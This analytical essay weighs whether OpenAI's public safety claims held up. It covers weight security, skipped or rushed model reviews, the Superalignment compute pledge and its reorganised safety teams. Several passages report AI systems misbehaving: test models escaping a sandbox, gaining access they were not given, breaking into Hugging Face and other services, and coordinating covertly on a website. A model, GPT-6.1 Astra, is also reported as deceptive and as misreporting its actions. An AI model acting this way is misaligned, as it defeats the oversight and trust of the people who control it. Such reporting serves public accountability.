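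Much of the published criticism at the time applied to the whole industry. The head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, argued in a 2024 talk that *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. RAND thought adequate security might require much larger investments, starting at once. OpenAI's security may have been no worse than its competitors', but that would not make a misleading statement about it true. Stealing a model was also less dangerous then than it is now. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology, it would probably not do society great harm.

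*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which OpenAI published before either Aschenbrenner or Saunders had spoken publicly, proposed six new security measures that the company thought advanced AI would need. OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security further. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the company restricted access to sensitive information, introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection.

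That last measure sounds a lot like the rule OpenAI described in June 2024, that its research systems blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. The company may have extended the rule to more systems or found that the original was not strict enough. The 2025 changes came in response to accusations that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used OpenAI's models to build its own through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is a different danger from the one Saunders described, because a competitor can distill a model without stealing its weights.

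OpenAI's assurances grew firmer over time. In 2024 it mainly listed the controls it used. Later, in a document about its partnerships with foreign governments, it wrote that it invested in monitoring and auditing so that access was "tightly controlled and rigorously enforced". The later statement also implies that the controls work, which makes it easier to refute.

### The AI agents that got out in 2026

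On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. It had been testing the models' hacking ability, and one of them was a research prototype that it never meant to release. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A week later OpenAI added that the models had also got into accounts on four other online services and that it had found a few similar cases in other tests. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

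Anthropic made a similar disclosure the same month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company's agents had entered the networks of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In August, 29 House Democrats signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic. Both groups asked how the agents had escaped and how the companies had been monitoring them.

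OpenAI was more open about this incident than about the 2023 break-in, but it had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion the week before. Even so, Toner said that OpenAI should share "far more details" with the public so that others could learn from the case, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's June 2024 post about research infrastructure can be compared with the incident because, unlike Altman's Senate testimony, it covered systems on which the company was still developing models. OpenAI wrote that outgoing traffic from those systems could reach only approved destinations. In July 2026, its models reached the open internet from a research environment and then another company's servers.

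Even so, this does not show that the post was false. OpenAI had described a control that it used, and its models got around it two years later. The company had also written in 2024 that its security features would change over time. A critic could object more strongly to the word "isolated". In its July disclosure, OpenAI wrote that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment", which was a generous description because its models had just gotten out of it.

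OpenAI promised stricter controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. In a later technical report, OpenAI listed network and access protections across all its research systems, regular automated security tests, better monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents.

### Blumenthal's letter and Robinson's essay

On 9 September 2026 Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman that the agents' activity had been broader than OpenAI had disclosed. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate with one another for weeks. The researchers suggested that by June, a month before its first public disclosure, OpenAI had known about this and had taken steps to cut off access. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times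 report that the company had given METR and Redwood data on only one week. He quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

This is a claim that OpenAI disclosed less than it knew. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its models had used various public websites without breaking into them, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion "based on our review to date". If the company already knew in June that its agents had taken over a website for weeks, it left something important out of that update, even if it could defend each sentence.

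Blumenthal relied on press reports and outside research, and he put many of his points as questions. The June date is the point most worth checking, because OpenAI's incident records should show when its staff first noticed the posts. He also objected that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier, was "less monitorable" than earlier models. OpenAI had disclosed that itself, so this complaint is about its judgement in releasing the model rather than a failure to disclose.

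David Robinson resigned a few weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that AI companies should work more like the nuclear and aviation industries, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He thought the errors behind the summer's incidents were typical of OpenAI because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

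OpenAI's June 2024 post called flexibility "essential to achieve both security and functional requirements". Robinson and the company seem to agree that its researchers could bend the rules, but to disagree about how dangerous this was. His account is credible because he watched a dozen launches from inside the company. But he worked on safety reports, and press coverage of his essay mentions no weakness in the controls that protect the model weights.

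A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also told Reuters that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had shelved a planned launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

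### Does a failure in 2026 support a claim about 2023?

Most of what happened in the 2026 Hugging Face incident has little bearing on whether Saunders was right that OpenAI's engineers could have copied GPT-4 several years earlier. Saunders worried that people would get into the place where OpenAI kept its weights, whereas the incident involved models getting out of a test environment, and OpenAI's disclosure describes no theft of weights. The company had also changed its controls at least once in the meantime.

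The intruders also differed in skill. Most of the engineers Saunders had in mind were presumably not expert hackers, while the models of 2026 were so good at hacking that OpenAI was running a special test to measure their skill. Controls that would stop almost any employee might not stop these models.

One part of the incident does resemble what Saunders described. OpenAI said that before the models reached the internet, they gained more access within its research systems than it had given them. The models were already inside the company's network and got past its internal limits, roughly as Saunders said his colleagues could have.

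Anthropic's disclosure weakens the inference. If agents also escaped from tests at a competitor, such models may be hard for any company to contain, and OpenAI's habits in 2023 may have had little to do with the escapes.

The incident supports Saunders's explanation for the flaw, that OpenAI resisted security measures that slowed research, more than it supports his claim that the flaw existed. When the company announced stricter controls in 2026 "at the cost of research velocity", it confirmed that the trade-off was real and that its research systems had looser controls until then. Robinson, who joined in about spring 2023 and overlapped with Saunders for most of a year, also blamed speed. A company that put speed first in 2026 may well have done so in 2023, when it was smaller and had less reason to expect an attack.

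That makes a weakness like the one Saunders described more plausible, but does not show that this particular weakness existed. An OpenAI security record from 2022 or 2023 that described the weakness and gave the date someone fixed it would be far better evidence than anything that happened in 2026.

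## Did OpenAI release models before its safety reviews were finished?

Some of OpenAI's critics say that the company or its partner Microsoft skipped a safety review altogether, while others say that OpenAI allowed too little time for one. People often combine the two complaints, as Saunders did when he told the Senate that OpenAI had put "deployment over rigor", but an outsider has to check them differently. A dated record can prove that someone broke a rule by skipping a required review. But both sides may agree that a review lasted a week and still disagree about whether that was enough.

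### GPT-4 in India

The best-documented case of a skipped review involved an OpenAI model in a Microsoft product. Microsoft explained in a 2023 policy document that the two companies had agreed on levels of capability at which their joint Deployment Safety Board would review models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft added that they had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several advanced models, "including GPT-4".

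Kokotajlo gave a different account of the 2022 test in India, telling the New York Times that Microsoft had put what staff believed was GPT-4 into a new version of its Bing search engine without the board's approval. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. He had also heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

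In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney and professed its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the same behaviour months earlier, and that one had complained of hostile replies in November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020", but did not say in that statement which model the chatbot was using two years later. Most readers would have concluded that people in India had seen only older technology.

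In 2024, Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but it later confirmed that they had. The denial may have been an honest mistake, because a company that runs many small experiments on a search engine can lose track of which model each one used. But Kokotajlo, who had heard the story second-hand, was right that the tests had used an OpenAI model.

The evidence that the test lacked approval comes from people who were at OpenAI. Toner told the Senate that it did, and Campbell later told the jury the same in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. This part of the claim therefore counts as corroborated, although both women may have relied on what colleagues told them.

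Campbell also testified that she did not think this model was dangerous in itself, TechCrunch reported. That makes the episode less alarming but does not excuse the missing review, because the companies created the board to learn whether a model was dangerous before the public used it. If GPT-4 had been dangerous, they would have found out only after tens of thousands of people in India had access to it. The rule covered "downstream deployment" as well as releases, and putting a model into a search engine for that many people seems to fit that phrase, even if Microsoft could argue that a limited trial is not a "release".

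OpenAI's share of the blame is harder to judge. Microsoft ran the test in India, and OpenAI had warned it about adding the technology to Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. But in 2023 Altman told senators that after developing GPT-4, OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving it before making it publicly available. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so that period must have begun by September 2022. Members of the public in India were therefore almost certainly using an early version of GPT-4 through Bing while OpenAI was still testing it.

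OpenAI could argue that Altman's sentence is true because "publicly available" means a general release. Microsoft's statement that the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 could also be true, if the review came after the India test and before the general launch. Even so, a senator or an official who read either statement would have misunderstood who had access to the model and when.

### The model that Murati sent for review

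In a deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that a new model could skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

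By Murati's own account, the model did get its review. Harrison Dupré left this ending out when retelling the story, so readers of only that version could easily have concluded that OpenAI had released an unreviewed model.

Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI had announced the model, a successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. McCauley, the former board member, also testified that Altman had misled people about whether it needed an internal review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

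Peters does not name the model in Murati's story, but the details are so similar that it was probably GPT-4 Turbo. If so, Molo's version conflicts with Murati's sworn testimony that she sent the model for review. If Murati was talking about a different model, Molo needed separate evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the board.

Molo asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert on nonprofits, to assume that Molo's version of events was true. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about good governance and had no first-hand knowledge of the events. He estimated his fees from Musk's side at $300,000 to $375,000.

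That leaves the narrower allegation that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice. Murati made it under oath, and she had taken part in both conversations. McCauley's evidence supports hers, though McCauley may have heard the story from Murati or from someone Murati had told. Altman may also have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati described the difference between Altman's and Kwon's accounts as "misalignment", but when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." Kwon is best placed to clear this up.

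Murati's account, if accurate, suggests that the safeguard was fragile. She was senior enough to doubt the chief executive's word and check it with the company's top lawyer, but a more junior employee might have gone ahead with the launch. Even if entirely accurate, her account does not show that OpenAI misled the public about its reviews, because this review took place.

### What the directors knew

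Unlike the safety board, OpenAI's board of directors could dismiss the chief executive, but it could act on a missed review only if it heard about it.

According to an account of Altman's 2023 removal summarised by Windows Central, he had the chance to tell the directors about the India test and did not. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Shivon Zilis, another former director, described a similar problem with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so a jury might well discount her evidence, but other directors without such ties to Musk told the court much the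 same about Altman.

McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, said in her deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. Toner told the court that the directors worried Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get his way. Murati's account of what he did with the lawyers' advice fits that description. Sutskever, also a director, wrote in a 52-page memo to the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

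Little of this was about whether any particular model was safe. Toner said the directors fired Altman because they were worried about his leadership and his relationships with investors, more than about ChatGPT's safety. Murati said her own criticism was "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain their decision more fully.

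The testimony about what Altman told the directors does not by itself show that anyone deceived the public. But it is relevant to his public assurance to the Senate that OpenAI's structure kept the company focused on its mission. McCauley testified that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", and that this depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. If they did not, the structure was weaker in practice than senators would have thought.

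### Altman's evidence and the verdict

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyers confronted him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said. He replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely, and said of OpenAI, "Mr. Musk did try to kill it" (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Axios reported no specific reply to Murati's account about the lawyers, and Altman's general claim of honesty does not establish what he told her about one model.

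Other witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. Miller (2026) reported that one of them, the company's "chief futurist", said Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting when he questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety. His account has no bearing on whether OpenAI reviewed its models properly, though it may have damaged Musk's standing with the jury.

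Campbell also said in her evidence that, after the board reinstated Altman, the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When OpenAI closed her team, she saw no other job there where she could do the work she cared about. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that its commercial business served its mission. They asked whether she understood that AI development needed massive computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also said she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. That support makes it harder to dismiss her as a long-standing enemy of Altman's, though it has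 little to do with how OpenAI tested its models.

The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors were not asked to decide whether OpenAI reviewed its models properly, so we can't learn that from the verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned before testimony began, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*).

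Safety was part of the argument about OpenAI's charitable mission. In his closing speech, Molo listed the failure to prioritise AI safety among the ways OpenAI had departed from its founding charter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But a juror could have believed all of Murati's deposition and still found for OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no documents corroborated Musk's story, she was talking about the terms of his donations, not safety reviews.

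The trial has been more useful as a source of evidence. Former executives and directors had to testify under oath, and an archive on Hugging Face lists the exhibits and links to copies. The exhibits include text messages between Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, from the days after the board fired Altman. Outsiders had no comparable evidence when Kokotajlo first spoke to the Times.

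### One week for GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is about how the company carried out its safety review. Everyone agrees that the review took place. The Washington Post reported that July that this was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for outside auditors and for human evaluators with advanced training in biology if the risks seemed high enough. According to the Post, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

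OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it had not cut corners on its safety process. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the schedule had been tight but that a week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's side therefore accepts how long the review took and disputes only the claim that it was inadequate.

The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. They were not objecting that the company had released something dangerous, so a good test result does not answer them. The review was hurried but real if OpenAI would have called off the launch over a bad result, and a formality if it would have launched on the same day anyway. The GPT-4o launch does not show which is true, because the tests gave the company no reason to stop.

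The framework bases a model's release on its level of risk and sets no minimum testing time, so a one-week review could comply with it. The public statement most open to challenge was Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI conducts "extensive testing" before each release. He cited the six months the company spent on GPT-4 as an example. Senators might reasonably have expected OpenAI to spend a similar amount of time on later models, but he did not promise that.

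Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July 2024 about its security, the Post's report and other complaints from former staff. Led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, they asked about the "integrity" of OpenAI's safety testing and its "fidelity to its public promises and mission", according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024). They also asked whether the company would let independent experts test its systems before release, and gave it until 13 August to reply.

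OpenAI responded publicly on X before that deadline, writing that it would not release a model that crossed the framework's "medium" risk threshold "until we're confident we can do so safely". This was a clear commitment, but it did not address the complaint about GPT-4o. A company can become confident after a week of testing or after six months, and the senators wanted to know whether OpenAI's confidence was justified. OpenAI could have answered by telling them when testing of GPT-4o began and ended, which tests it ran and which it left out.

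### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, while some testers of a later model had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, asked about the story, a spokesperson said the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

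Automation could reasonably explain at least part of the drop in testing time. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers in an afternoon, which might take a team of people weeks. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the drop look steeper than it was, because Altman's six months included work to improve the model as well as test it, while the week spent on GPT-4o was for evaluations under the Preparedness Framework.

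But an automated test can only look for dangers that someone has already thought of. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a review of a few days will miss some problems no matter how fast the computers are, because people need time to try unexpected things. OpenAI could test its explanation by running its automated evaluations on the early version of GPT-4. Its defence would be much stronger if the evaluations found in days what had taken people two months.

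The spokesperson also referred Obsolete to an updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published shortly after the newsletter asked for comment. The new policy may improve later reviews, but it is not evidence of how thoroughly the company tested the models it had already released.

Even insiders may not always be able to tell whether OpenAI did the safety work it promised. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This suggests poor internal oversight, but also that a former employee who says a test did not happen may just not have known about it.

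The Financial Times story is stronger evidence than Saunders's general complaint because it gives test durations that records could confirm. In its reported replies, OpenAI defended the speed of its tests more than it disputed the figures. The two sides are fairly close on whether the tests got shorter, but they disagree about whether shorter tests were worse. Outsiders would need the test results to judge that.

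### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the decision, and internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model would stay within limits set by users and accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each problem (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

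The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it shows the company acting on a bad test result. The decision was also expensive, since OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, within weeks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If OpenAI had treated its tests as a formality, it would have had a strong commercial reason to launch the model.

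All of this is compatible with the earlier complaints. OpenAI cancelled the launch two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and less than three weeks after Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the break-in. Releasing a model that strayed outside its permitted limits and misreported its actions would have been embarrassing at any time, and very hard to defend that September. OpenAI was under much less scrutiny in May 2024, so its decision in 2026 is weak evidence of whether it would have held back GPT-4o if a week of tests had gone badly.

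The cancellation also does not show that OpenAI had slowed down. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The two failed evaluations show that OpenAI's tests can catch some serious problems, but not how long the testers had, or whether they had enough time with the three models OpenAI released that month.

The decision did not satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta wrote that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations, and releasing a model after a short review would not prove them. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records. The most useful records would show,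 for each release, when OpenAI set the launch date, when testing began and ended, and any warnings testers sent to management in between.

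## Did OpenAI keep its public safety commitments?

Altman's assurance that OpenAI tests its models extensively was too vague to prove false. The company had made a more specific promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team.

### A fifth of what?

OpenAI's announcement described its pledge of compute, or computing power, in two ways. It first said that OpenAI was starting a team under Sutskever and Leike and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said that the 20% would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". The first wording sounds as if the new team would get the full 20%, but under the second, several teams could share it.

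The words "to date" limit the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had bought or reserved by July 2023, but a reader could easily miss them. The South China Morning Post left them out and described the pledge as 20% of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet ordered. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI (2023) confirmed that October, in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, that it meant a fixed amount, "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023".

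The timetable was unclear even to the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total arriving in the fourth.

As a made-up example of how much this matters, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 1,000 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year.

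| Year | OpenAI's total | 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% of the growing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 50 | 200 | 1,600 |
| All four | 15,000 | 200 | 800 | 3,000 |

If the pledge meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI owned, it would be 15 times as large as if it meant a fifth of the 2023 amount spread over four years. By the fourth year, the smaller version would take up less than 1% of the company's computing power.

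### What the team received

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The half-dozen people who said the Superalignment team never got anything close to its promised share of computing power also told Kahn that the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Murati, who later became an important witness against Altman, helped make the decisions.

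McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and they may well have sympathised with the team. Five said the shortage got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that they had settled on a story together. The team published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

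The sources' account does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, only ten months into the four years. If it had spread the 20% evenly, the team would have received about 4% of the 2023 amount by then. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 a figure of around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That looks low even for a steady rate, though OpenAI could have planned to catch up later. The refusals are stronger evidence against the company, because if it meant to deliver later, it could have told the team when.

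In July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would honour the 20% commitment or, if it would not, what share of its computing power it was giving to safety research. Altman answered on X that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post. In its written reply to the senators, OpenAI also maintained that it had never meant the commitment for one team alone.

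The July 2023 announcement supports only part of Altman's version. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but it pledged the computing power to "superintelligence alignment" and described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Altman's version lets the company count computing power used for either kind of work. He also left out the words "secured to date", so his version sounds larger than the original, although it is easier to meet.

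In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitored. This is a real use of computing power for safety, and Altman's version of the pledge would count it. Since OpenAI is much larger than it was in 2023, monitoring alone might satisfy that version, even if the research that Leike and Sutskever announced got no computing power.

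The amount OpenAI promised was therefore clear, but the timetable and the recipient were not. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company can still say it is on course. Leike's complaint about computing power is corroborated, but the claim that OpenAI broke its pledge is disputed. To settle the dispute, the company would need to publish how much computing power it had secured by mid-2023 and which work it has counted towards the 20%.

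### What happened to the safety teams

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, it told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. It said it had folded them into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the journalist Aaron Holmes contrasted this with keeping them "cloistered", but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would prioritize safety enough.

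Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's resignation post by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took them to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to control much more powerful ones. If he was right, OpenAI was changing the kind of safety work it did as well as reassigning the staff who did it.

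The AGI Readiness team closed that October, and other departments absorbed its work. The Next Web reported no reason from OpenAI for the closure other than Miles Brundage's resignation. It also described a later team, Mission Alignment, as the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave its leader the title of "chief futurist".

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics responded that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, since a team can have more influence on how engineers build a model but less power to stop its release.

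OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team at the end of that month. The company denied disbanding the team and called the change streamlining. According to The Next Web, nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The outlet also made a case for the change, arguing that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that splitting it up puts the analysis next to the engineering.

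When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it pledged four years of computing power and set a goal of solving the superalignment problem in that time, while warning that it might fail. It did not promise to keep the team for four years, so closing the team did not contradict the announcement, although it gave outsiders less reason to believe what OpenAI had said. OpenAI made no comparable promise about the AGI Readiness team.

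The Preparedness team is different because OpenAI had promised in writing to have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, committed the company to "a dedicated team" that would run evaluations and send a monthly report to its leadership and board. Closing the team in 2024 would have broken this commitment. But the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, gave oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, working with the head of the safety organisation, and no longer required a separate team. A spokesperson said that month that several teams shared the preparedness work. The promise had lapsed by the summer of 2026, so OpenAI would not have broken it even if the Financial Times was right.

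An outsider would do better to ask whether the safety work survived. Much of the expertise left OpenAI in 2024. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who had left in the months before Superalignment closed. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight departed safety researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI cannot have transferred their work to another team just by reassigning their colleagues.

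The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to OpenAI. The company slowed the training of its most capable models in August and cancelled a launch in September, both after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. Someone inside the company could evidently still raise a concern and have it acted on. OpenAI could make a stronger case by publishing how many people work on catastrophic risks and who has the authority to stop a release.

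### The versions that Adler thought OpenAI was not testing

Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, raised a more technical question about the tests. Companies can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on chosen examples to make it better at one kind of task. After training on the right material, a model that seems mediocre at biology may become much more useful to someone planning an attack. If testers make such a version themselves and it still cannot help much, they have good reason to think the ordinary model is safe in that respect. Otherwise, they learn what a determined person might get out of the model.

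OpenAI had promised in its December 2023 framework to test "enhanced models" so that its evaluations would cover the "worst case" it knew of. In a later passage, it specified that it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. A misuse vector is a way of doing harm with the model, such as designing a weapon.

Before OpenAI revised this policy, Adler praised it in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable" and said no other company had committed to as much. But after reviewing OpenAI's published reports, he concluded that it was "not clear" the company was following through.

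That is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI skipped the tests, because a company may run a test without describing it. Adler had worked at OpenAI, but he based this argument on public documents. A commenter called Daniel, who said his team had started work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled colleagues agreeing that they would get to fine-tuning "eventually". He was sad that it was still not the norm almost three years later. His comment supports Adler's argument about industry practice, but he did not describe any particular OpenAI release.

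Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model before release, because users later find new ways to improve it. This is true, but OpenAI had promised to test only the worst case "we know of". It could have kept that promise by fine-tuning a version of the model for each danger and testing it.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Adler directly. When it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had said that its testers used "custom fine-tuning" to bring out the model's abilities. This is some evidence that it kept the promise for that model, although it is unclear from the phrase which dangerous skills the testers trained it in. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policies after GPT-4.1's release in April 2025, the company pointed to its new framework, as it had when Obsolete asked about testing times.

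OpenAI said it "will" run tests on a particular kind of model, a commitment clear enough that failing to run them would break it. Whether OpenAI ran the tests remains unverified. The relevant period lasted only 16 months, from 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025, so OpenAI could answer Adler by listing the models it released in that time and the fine-tuned versions it tested for each.

### How OpenAI rewrote its framework

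In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that testers should match their methods to the access an attacker would have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Adler wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he added that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated (both quoted in Fortune, 2025).

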